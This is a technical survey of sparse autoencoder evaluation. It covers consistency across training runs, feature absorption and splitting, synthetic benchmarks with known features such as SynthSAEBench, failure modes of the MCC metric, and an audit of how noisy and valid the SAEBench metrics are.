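On Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook's L2 weight penalty increased the share of live latents that matched between runs. It also more than doubled the live latents' average similarity to their nearest counterparts in another run, to about 0.7. But about 90% of the latents died. Narrower SAEs agree more anyway, so the penalty may help mainly by shrinking the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect this is largely the case, but they have not yet compared their SAEs with unpenalised ones that start with the same number of live latents.

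The evidence that the surviving latents are also more useful has a similar weakness. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it, but these rates include only latents that had a valid explanation. All 300 sampled latents from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%, and most of the improvement disappears.

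*Beyond SAEs* changes how training finds the activations. An ordinary encoder computes them in a single step, which can leave them far from the best values for the current dictionary. In the simulation with about 3,000 features, the activations of a trained ReLU SAE had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Recomputing them separately for each input, with the same decoder, raised the correlation to 0.975. The proposed method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), therefore has no encoder and repeats three steps:

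1. Hold the dictionary fixed and search for the non-negative activations that best balance reconstruction error against an L1 penalty on each input.
2. Keep the latents that this search selected and adjust their strengths without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Hold the activations fixed and update the dictionary, with an extra penalty on very similar directions that are active on the same input.

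The researchers compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two image models and two small language models, at three widths and three levels of sparsity. ConSDL's decoder directions had an average matched similarity of 0.84, 17.6% above the average for the other designs, and its activations had an average correlation of 0.78, 35.9% above the others' average. Compared with the best competitor on each score, ConSDL was 1.9% higher on similarity and 13.3% higher on correlation, so the improvement is clearer in when latents fire than in their directions. ConSDL takes more resources to train, and the researchers did not test it on models with billions of parameters.

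A poor dictionary can score well on consistency if it contains many near-duplicate latents. In an experiment on the image model CLIP, removing the method's penalty on similar directions raised decoder similarity from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of near-duplicates from one to 5,564 out of 12,288 latents. A direction that appears many times in each run is easy to match, so duplicates raise the average without adding information. A consistency score therefore needs to be reported with counts of duplicate and dead latents.

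Splitting can also persist when runs agree more, because different runs can split a concept in the same way. One ReLU latent for CLIP responds to beer bottles and related objects in general. Five ConSDL latents with directions close to it respond to more specific things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. About 9,000 of ConSDL's latents were consistent between runs, compared with 4,000 of ReLU's, and some of the additional ones are finer divisions of this kind.

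### Two runs with the same error

Absorption gives the simplest case in which perfect agreement is misleading. Take perpendicular features $f_1$ and $f_2$, where $f_2$ occurs only alongside $f_1$. As the derivation for the original absorption rate showed, the sparsity penalty favours a child latent that contains both. With full absorption and decoder directions of length 1, a run learns $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If a second run does the same, the two dictionaries are identical and their PW-MCC is 1.0. Compared with the true features, each has a GT-MCC of only

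$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.85$$

The table compares this with the other possible pairs of runs.

| First run | Second run | Agreement between runs | Average agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Faithful | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faithful | Absorption | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Absorption | Absorption | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Agreement is lowest when exactly one run is right. If a better training method brought every run to the lowest loss, the faithful run in the second row would become an absorbing one, and agreement would rise from 0.85 to 1.00 while accuracy fell. Repeating the training exposes errors that depend on the starting weights, but not errors that lower the loss or that the data cause in every run. It doesn't expose hedging either, because the same correlations between features affect every SAE that is too narrow.

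Song and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this case, because a hierarchy violates its conditions. Their version for TopK SAEs requires the training data to include every possible combination of up to $k$ latents, including "pig" without "mammal", which never occurs.

The favourable evidence from simulations also does not test whether agreement detects an error that every run shares. In the third row of the table, PW-MCC is higher than GT-MCC, although Song and colleagues describe it as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC. *Beyond SAEs* reports a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across runs and recovery of the true directions, over many methods and settings. But each feature in that simulation was present or absent independently of the others, so no feature depended on a parent and this kind of absorption could not arise. The correlation shows only that agreement detects failures to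 learn the dictionary at all. ConSDL's penalty on similar directions would not help with absorption either, since it applies only to latents that fire together, and with full absorption the parent and child never do.

Results on Gemma 2 2B suggest that the problem extends beyond small examples. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE had about ten times the absorption rate of a Matryoshka SAE. On the same layer and at the same width, Song and colleagues found BatchTopK more consistent, with a PW-MCC of 0.74 against 0.58 for Matryoshka. A developer who chose between these designs by consistency would therefore pick the one with far more absorption. The comparison is only approximate, because the two teams trained their SAEs separately and at different sparsity levels.

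### Disagreement without a clear error

Low agreement is also ambiguous. If several directions describe the same data equally well, different runs may learn different ones without any of them being wrong. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* presents evidence that this happens with many unstable latents.

The researchers tested whether unstable latents from different runs lie in the same part of the activation space, even though their individual directions differ. They trained a linear classifier to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on another run, with an F1 score of about 0.73 for latents that had no counterpart anywhere. They also found that the main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for its own.

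The shared region is fairly large. The effective dimension of the unstable latents was 59 to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A random direction would have about 65% of its squared length inside a 500-dimensional region, so the overlap between runs has to be compared with that baseline. The classifier is stronger evidence of a shared region, because it could not recognise the unstable latents of a new run if their region were random.

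A simulation shows how such a region can produce unstable latents. It used 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Across runs, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 had a counterpart in another run only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, so the data give little evidence of which of the 20 features were present.

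However, a free choice of directions within the plane can't be the whole explanation. If each run had placed 20 latents at random angles in it, nearly every latent would have had a neighbour within the 46° that the threshold allows. The SAEs must have used fewer latents there, crowded them together, or made the error of mixing the plane with other features. The researchers say that the simulation demonstrates a possible mechanism but does not prove that this mechanism accounts for every unstable latent in a language model.

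Dictionaries that disagree between runs can also be better for some purposes. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. One of these needed about 28 active latents per input, compared with 69 for a standard SAE that degraded the model's predictions by the same amount. But the method's latents were not robust to a change of seed. Anyone selecting SAEs by consistency alone would therefore reject a method that describes the model's behaviour with fewer active latents.

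Combining several runs can make a dictionary more stable without changing the loss. The study of the 96 SAEs pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. It was slightly better at detecting labelled concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) but worse at disabling the detector for one class without harming the others (0.090 against 0.107). Some of its latents moved towards less recurrent directions during this training, so reconstruction seems to benefit from some directions that other runs do not find.

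## Tests on data whose true features are known

Researchers can use synthetic data to find errors that occur in every training run and so can't be found by repeating the training. Because they chose the features in the data, they can check every learned direction and every firing against them.

Data with known features can also be used to test a metric. A researcher trains SAEs of varying quality, computes the metric on each one without using the true features, and checks whether the resulting ranking matches how well the SAEs recovered those features. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the metric on a language model, whose true features are unknown.

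### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

Most earlier synthetic data sets were small, often with fewer than ten features, and each paper tended to build its own. In February 2026, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench* as a shared and much larger alternative. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees and the other 5,504 belong to none. Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren.

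The generator makes each activation vector in four steps:

1. It draws a normally distributed number for every feature and marks the feature as present if the number exceeds a threshold. The numbers are weakly correlated, so some features occur together more often than chance would predict.
2. It removes any child whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent remain, it keeps one at random, just as a single animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
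3. It gives each remaining feature a strength, which averages about 5 for the most frequent features and 4 for the rarest. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant vector.

With $c_i$ as the strength of feature $i$ (zero if absent), $d_i$ as its direction and $b$ as the constant vector, the result is

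$$x = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

The threshold in the first step sets how often a feature occurs. For a feature with probability $p_i$, a standard normal variable exceeds the threshold with that probability. The most common feature occurs on 40% of inputs and has a threshold of 0.25, while the rarest occur on 0.05% and have a threshold of 3.29. Between these extremes, frequency falls with rank as in Zipf's law, which describes how a few words make up much of a text while most words are rare.

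The second step would make children too rare, so the generator raises their chances beforehand. If a child should occur on 1% of inputs and its parent occurs on 10%, the generator gives the child a 10% chance in the first step, then raises that chance further to make up for inputs where a sibling displaces it.

The directions are nearly random. A feature's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap by a similar amount. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU, so they could run five seeds for every setting.

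### Three scores and the faults they register

The benchmark compares directions with GT-MCC. With 4,096 latents, this score averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so the 12,288 unmatched features do not lower it.

The second score, uniqueness, is a test for duplicates. It finds the true feature closest in direction to each latent, and counts how many different features appear:

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{number of different features among the closest matches}}{\text{number of latents}}$$

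The third score measures how well each latent's firing detects its closest feature, using precision, recall and F1 averaged over the latents.

The earlier pair of perpendicular parent and child features, present on 25% and 5% of inputs, shows how different faults affect these scores. Under full absorption, the child latent's direction depends on the relative strength of the two features. If one is three quarters as strong as the other, the direction has components of 0.6 and 0.8.

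| Dictionary | GT-MCC | Uniqueness | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full absorption, child feature stronger | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Full absorption, parent feature stronger | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Two identical parent latents, none for the child | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two latents that each cover half of the parent's cases, none for the child | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
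| A single latent with hedging | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mean F1 averages how well each latent detects some feature, so it does not penalize missing or duplicated features. It also does not detect hedging, since a latent can fire at exactly the right times with a slightly wrong direction. GT-MCC and uniqueness do not measure firing, so they would not change if the parent latent kept its direction but failed to fire in most of the cases where it should.

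The two absorption rows have identical firing patterns, but their F1 scores differ greatly. In the second row, the child latent's direction is closer to the parent feature, so it is scored as a parent detector, though it fires on only a fifth of the parent's cases. Parents and children in SynthSAEBench have nearly the same average strength, so small differences could determine which of the two results an absorbing latent gets.

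None of the three is an absorption score. Absorption lowers a parent latent's recall without lowering its precision, but other faults can do the same. Because the generator specifies every parent and child feature, a researcher could count absorption directly by recording how often a parent latent is inactive when its child feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report such a count.

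### Which designs recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on all measures. Matching pursuit SAEs, whose encoder selects latents one at a time, reconstructed best but recovered the features poorly.

Matryoshka's lead shrank at low L0, where many of its latents almost never fired. A change to the training loss that helps revive such latents improved its scores, so the decline probably comes from training rather than the nested design.

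The best GT-MCC was 0.78, but an SAE of this width can't realistically reach 1.00. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), by one of the benchmark's developers, reports that a decoder with 4,096 latents reached only about 0.87 when trained on the true activations, in effect with a perfect encoder. The remaining error probably comes from hedging, since three quarters of the features have no latent.

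To test the effect of superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more, and most designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, but their GT-MCC and F1 fell, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would wrongly conclude that they had improved. More overlap gives a flexible encoder more ways to assemble the same vector from the wrong directions, which improves its reconstruction without any gain in accuracy.

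Stronger correlations between features also raised the explained variance of most SAE designs. They slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on GT-MCC, as we would expect if SAEs mix features that often occur together. Changing the complexity of the correlation pattern made almost no difference.

The effect of hierarchy is less clear. In a version with two children per feature and trees six levels deep, the designs ranked in roughly the same order, and the standard SAE did poorly on every score. But the published experiments change the shape of the trees without removing them, so they do not show how much of the shortfall is due to hierarchy.

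When feature strengths varied more from input to input, GT-MCC, which scores directions, rose in every design, but F1, which scores firing, fell. Strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. The standard SAE had the best GT-MCC under these conditions, so the ranking of designs by GT-MCC also depends on how the generator assigns strengths.

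SAE architectures ranked differently on data from another generator. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with widely varying frequencies. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7 to 9%. Matryoshka SAEs may lead on SynthSAEBench partly because their nested training suits the benchmark's data, which contain trees of general and specific features.

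### A language model with known neurons

Researchers have also looked for known features in trained networks. In 2024, several used models that play board games, because a program can label every square of the board exactly. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites one such study, in which Robert Huben found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 board features from a model trained on Othello. However, these models do not process language, and they may represent a position in different terms from the labels, which describe the board.

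Korznikov and colleagues took another approach and built a small language model whose own neurons serve as the answer. It has five layers and 256-dimensional activation vectors, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each layer contains a feedforward block with 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can fire on any token. The block's output is therefore

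$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,v_i$$

where $S$ is the set of active neurons, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the output. An SAE assumes that activations have exactly this form, and here the assumption is true.

The neurons can stand in for features only if they are meaningful, and there is good evidence that they are. A language model described 100 randomly chosen neurons and used the descriptions to predict where they fire. It was correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to loud noises, for example, and another to the lesson at the end of a story.

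The researchers then trained an SAE with 8,192 latents, eight active at a time to match the true numbers, on the outputs of one block. They also trained a transcoder, which has a similar structure but predicts a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. They measured recovery by MMCS, averaging over the true vectors. The table gives the results for several designs, each over three seeds.

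| Design | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.365 | 0.559 |

A random dictionary of this size would reach about 0.24, so the SAEs learned something about the neurons but recovered few of them closely. This poor recovery does not show in their reconstruction error, which was less than 4% of the output's variance for the TopK SAE with the correct settings.

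Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective. They argue that an SAE trained only to reconstruct can learn convenient directions that the model does not use, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the block does across many inputs. This is plausible, but the transcoder can also find the active neurons more easily. It receives the same input as the neurons, and one linear step followed by TopK can identify the active ones exactly. The SAE receives only a 256-dimensional sum of vectors drawn from a set of 8,192, and its one-step encoder cannot perfectly infer the active neurons from that sum, even with the correct decoder. The gap persisted in designs whose selection rule differed from the model's own, but the transcoder received the neurons' input in all of them.

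Matryoshka SAEs came last here but first on SynthSAEBench. The neurons here were not designed to form trees, and the model selects a fixed number of them per token, which suits TopK. The scores both measure directions but differ slightly, since MMCS lets several true vectors share one latent and GT-MCC does not. A ranking on one kind of known data is therefore weak evidence about the ranking on another.

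The comparison also covers only directions. The researchers know which neurons fire on every token, so they could measure missed firings as well, but the published results do not include them. A neuron is not the same as a labelled concept. If a general concept were spread over several neurons, an SAE that gave it a single latent would score worse, even though its description is reasonable.

### When MCC misjudges recovery

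A recovery score can be misleading even when the true features are known. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested MCC and other measures of recovery on codes they constructed by hand. They did not train a model, so any wrong score had to come from the metric.

Their MCC pairs learned codes with true factors by the correlation of their values across samples, whereas the MCC in SynthSAEBench uses the similarity of their directions. Their score therefore depends on how the true factors are correlated with each other.

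Their worked case has three factors with equal variance. $Z_1$ is independent of the others, while $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ have a correlation of $\rho$. The codes recover the first factor perfectly and mix the other two:

$$\hat Z_1 = Z_1, \qquad \hat Z_2 = Z_2 + \varepsilon Z_3, \qquad \hat Z_3 = \varepsilon Z_2 + Z_3$$

The number $\varepsilon$ controls how much mixing there is. Each mixed code has the same correlation $r$ with its own factor, and the score averages these two correlations with the perfect match for $Z_1$:

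$$r = \frac{1+\rho\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon(\varepsilon+2\rho)}}, \qquad \mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1+2r}{3}$$

The mixing stays the same down each column of the next table, but the score does not.

| Correlation $\rho$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| −0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the second and third codes are identical, so they can't distinguish the two factors. The score is still 0.98 when the factors have a strong positive correlation, because their sum then rises and falls with both. At a correlation of −0.9, the same codes score 0.48.

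Other failures of MCC are closer to the distortions in SAEs. Joshi and colleagues found that codes for only one of ten independent factors score 1.0, because MCC averages over matched pairs and leaves out the other nine factors. GT-MCC in SynthSAEBench shares this property. MCC also fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the researchers divided each factor among more codes, although the codes together still determined the factor. MCC therefore penalises something like splitting, but a low value could reflect either a harmless split or lost information.

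Small samples can also raise the score. For random codes, MCC grows with the number of codes relative to the number of samples. In one test with half as many codes as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. This is easy to avoid with synthetic data, because more samples can be generated, but harder with a few hundred labelled passages.

Joshi and colleagues advise keeping the number of codes below a tenth of the number of samples, reporting the score of random codes beside the real score, and stating whether the true factors are correlated. If there are more codes than factors, they recommend several metrics. For correlated factors they prefer $R^2$, which measures how well a regression on all the codes together predicts each factor.

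That last recommendation does not suit a test for absorption. Suppose a parent latent fires at 1 when the parent feature occurs alone and is silent when the child feature is present, while a child latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ when both features occur. The parent feature's value then equals the parent latent's activation plus $1/\sqrt{2}$ times the child latent's. A regression would fit this rule and give an $R^2$ of 1, even though the parent latent misses every case that involves the child.

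Correlated factors are less of a problem for GT-MCC. Its formula does not use their correlation, and if an SAE mixes two correlated features, the learned directions move away from the true ones and the score falls, as it should. A score based on activations can stay high, because a mixture of two features that usually occur together fires at nearly the same times as either one. Studies that report both kinds of score are therefore more informative than those that report only one.

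### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. The assumption behind SAEs, that features are linear directions, is true of this data by construction, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. A design that succeeds may still fail on a language model, where conditions are less favourable.

The benchmark data are harder than a large model's activations in at least one respect. Their features overlap more than trillions of random directions would in a modern language model, which has many more dimensions. An SAE could therefore fail on the benchmark because of this overlap and do better on a large model. The failures are most informative for models about the size of Gemma 2 2B, if the estimate of a billion features is roughly right.

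The trees are also simpler than the hierarchies in language. Every child has exactly one parent, whereas the word "short" belongs both to words that start with S and to adjectives. Siblings never occur together, but a sentence can mention both a dog and a bird. Parents and children have nearly perpendicular directions, while a language model may store related concepts in similar directions, and some of its features may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and add that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or the depth of their hierarchy.

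SynthSAEBench may produce more complete absorption than a language model would, because its settings make a child feature stronger as its parent becomes stronger. In the small experiments described earlier, absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied and the child's did not.

The benchmark reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models, which is some evidence that its results transfer to them. Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs have the reverse, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. Ordinary probes also outperform SAE latents in both settings. This agreement makes the data useful for studying why those patterns arise, but it is weaker evidence that a new result will transfer, since the developers already knew the patterns.

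An attempt to carry new results over from synthetic data to language models has been less successful. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, the developer had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search for better designs on the benchmark and occasionally gave it suggestions. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the supervised probes, and GT-MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change, an encoder that refines its activations over several steps, seemed to break on language models with the setting used for the synthetic data. With a gentler setting, the developer could not distinguish any gain from noise in SAEBench.

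The developer suspects some of the improvement is specific to this synthetic model, and plans to test future designs on a range of generators. A reader who ran a similar search reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, but also did not test it on language models. As more people optimise designs for the same fixed data, a high score on it becomes weaker evidence that an SAE is better in general.

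Tests on synthetic data, where the causes of a distortion are known, can show that the distortion is possible or that a metric misses it. Measuring how common the distortion is in a language model, or confirming a ranking of designs, requires tests on the language model itself.

No published study appears to have tested absorption or splitting metrics by correlating their scores with the true amount of absorption or splitting across a set of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compares other SAEBench scores with the ground truth on this synthetic data, but leaves out the absorption score because it measures a specific fault rather than general quality.

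The closest result is in *HiPACE*, by Zhang and colleagues, which uses "absorption" to mean the collapse of several children into one parent latent. They varied the correlation between siblings, the depth of the hierarchy and the sparsity of synthetic data, and their formula predicted where collapse would occur in each kind of setting. The experiments test a theory of when SAEs learn a different solution, under this reversed definition of absorption, but not whether a metric applied without knowledge of the true features would measure the missed firings correctly.

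The SAEBench absorption score would be easy to test this way. It needs only activations, labels and a probe, all of which SynthSAEBench can supply. A researcher could compare the score with the share of cases that each parent latent misses because a child latent carries its direction. The original absorption rate could not be computed on the same data because its ablation step requires a model that gives an answer. The sparse language model from Korznikov and colleagues gives answers, but a test on it would also need labelled concepts whose general and specific neurons have been identified.

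## Noise, ranking power and random baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits SAEBench by scoring the same SAE repeatedly, following scores during training and comparing them with ground truth on synthetic data. None of the six evaluations it covers measures absorption or splitting directly, but either distortion could lower their scores, and researchers have cited some of them as evidence about both.

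### Six indirect metrics

| Evaluation | Procedure | How a split or absorbed concept could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A classifier detects a labelled concept from its $k$ best latents, using five datasets | The chosen latents miss cases that other latents cover |
| sae-probes | The same test on 113 datasets, with a more careful choice of the classifier's weight penalty | As above |
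| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablating the $N$ latents most associated with an unwanted concept should remove a classifier's bias | Part of a split concept survives in latents outside the $N$ |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablating the $N$ latents for one class should harm that class's probe and no other | A latent that has absorbed a general concept also harms the probes for related classes |
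| Automated interpretation | One language model describes a latent, and another predicts from the description where it fires | "Words that start with S" wrongly predicts that the latent fires on "short" |
| RAVEL | Swapping latent values between two entities should change one attribute and leave the others alone | A "Paris" latent that contains both France and French cannot change one without the other |

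To see how SCR is scored, suppose a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses is 65% accurate on a balanced test set, and an unbiased classifier is 95% accurate. If ablating the SAE's gender latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 80%, the ablation has closed half the gap, and the score is 0.5. RAVEL's main score averages two others, one for changing the intended attribute and one for preserving the rest.

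Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR fell in most designs as the SAEs became wider. Ablating a fixed number $N$ of latents removes a smaller share of a wider SAE, but SCR still fell in most designs when they ablated more latents. They suspected splitting or absorption, so it is important to know whether SCR can be trusted.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, and changed only the evaluation's random seed, so any difference between runs is noise in the metric. The table shows some of the results.

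| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative variation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
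| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be significant at the 5% level. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one score. Since $s$ itself comes from only five runs, the calculation uses the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

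$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP with $N=10$, a standard setting, the threshold is about 0.039 and the mean score is 0.025, so a single run of the test can hardly distinguish a typical SAE from one that scores zero.

Averaging $S$ runs per SAE lowers the threshold to $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, or about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. The audit's text gives smaller multiples, 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from its formula. The noise differs between SAEs by up to a factor of two, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for other dictionaries.

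These thresholds apply to two particular SAEs. Comparing two designs adds a second source of noise, because retraining either SAE with a new seed would also change its score.

### Separating SAEs during and after training

For the next test, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents, and saved checkpoints during training. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs most clearly. Its spread across the four was 14 times its fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, compared with about 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and 1.8 times for automated interpretation.

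TPP fell during training in all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of $N=10$. Chanin assumes that training improves an SAE, and so treats these drops as a failure of the metrics. But training may not improve absorption, which Paulo and Belrose report increases with longer training, so a score that absorption lowers could fall even if the metric works. The case against SCR and TPP therefore depends more on the synthetic data, where the correct answer is known.

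Researchers who tune a design usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested portions each training step used, with three seeds per variant. For each of 34 scores, the audit estimated how much of the variance came from the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven scores, a level that noise alone would exceed less than once in a thousand trials. Four of the seven are basic statistics (three measures of reconstruction and the share of live latents). The other three are the sae-probes scores with one and five latents and RAVEL's main score.

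On nine scores, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. Random choices among four variants would also differ in all three cases 38% of the time, so this result is less bad than it sounds. The variants may also be about equally good at what some of the metrics measure, in which case those metrics should not separate them. Even so, a developer who trained each variant once and reported the winner on one of these scores would mostly be reporting the effect of the seed.

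The metrics' rankings also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Even the sparse probing rankings with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Each ranking contains only four SAEs, so individual correlations are imprecise, but the averages cover many pairs of metrics.

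### A perfect dictionary in 12th place

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven L0 levels, and built artificial versions of three evaluations. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so Chanin could not test them this way. The table shows each score's rank correlation with GT-MCC, the similarity between learned and true directions.

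| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=1$, 4 and 16 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, $N=10$, 100 and 500 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR, $N=10$, 100 and 500 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing row covers concepts made from two or three true features, such as "either of these two is present", all of them frequent enough that the SAE should have learned them. On these concepts, sparse probing agrees reasonably well with the ground truth. But on single features, its accuracy with 16 latents exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, while their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Single-feature probing therefore stops distinguishing between SAEs long before their directions are correct.

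Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, which had the 4,096 most frequent true features as its directions and their true strengths as its activations. SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The fixed number of ablations may be the cause. The perfect dictionary has a single latent for an unwanted feature, so when ten latents are ablated, the other nine ablations remove something else, which the classifier may need. An SAE that splits the feature among ten latents would lose nothing else. If this explanation is right, splitting can raise SCR, and removing 500 latents would harm the best dictionaries most, as the negative correlation suggests. A fall in SCR with width would then be poor evidence of splitting.

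SCR's correlation with GT-MCC among trained SAEs also varied across three variants of the synthetic data, from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five such SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics in the audit.

### The missing test of the absorption score

The audit leaves out the absorption score because it diagnoses a single fault. That is a good reason to exempt it from two of the tests, since an SAE can have little absorption and still be poor in other ways, and absorption may increase during training. But it is not a reason to skip repeated scoring, because a diagnostic test should also give the same result twice. The SAEBench paper does not report how much the absorption score varies between repeated measurements either.

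The spread between training runs in Dalili and Mahdavi's results for GPT-2 small is a rough guide for comparing designs, because it includes the effect of retraining. At an L0 of 120, the standard deviations for first letters were 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. By the formula above, two averages would need to differ by about 6 to 7 points for the difference to stand out from noise. Matryoshka's higher absorption on that model is well above this threshold, while the gap between TopK and BatchTopK, at less than 4 points, is below it.

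The audit affects one argument for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found a large lead for hierarchical designs on two evaluations, absorption and SCR. If SCR is unreliable, its result no longer corroborates Matryoshka's advantage on absorption, and the only evidence for that advantage is the absorption measurements themselves.

### SAEs with random parts

A metric can be repeatable and still give high scores to a dictionary that has learned little. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values:

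- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the procedure moves any that have strayed too far back within this limit.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

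The team compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table gives results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
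| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

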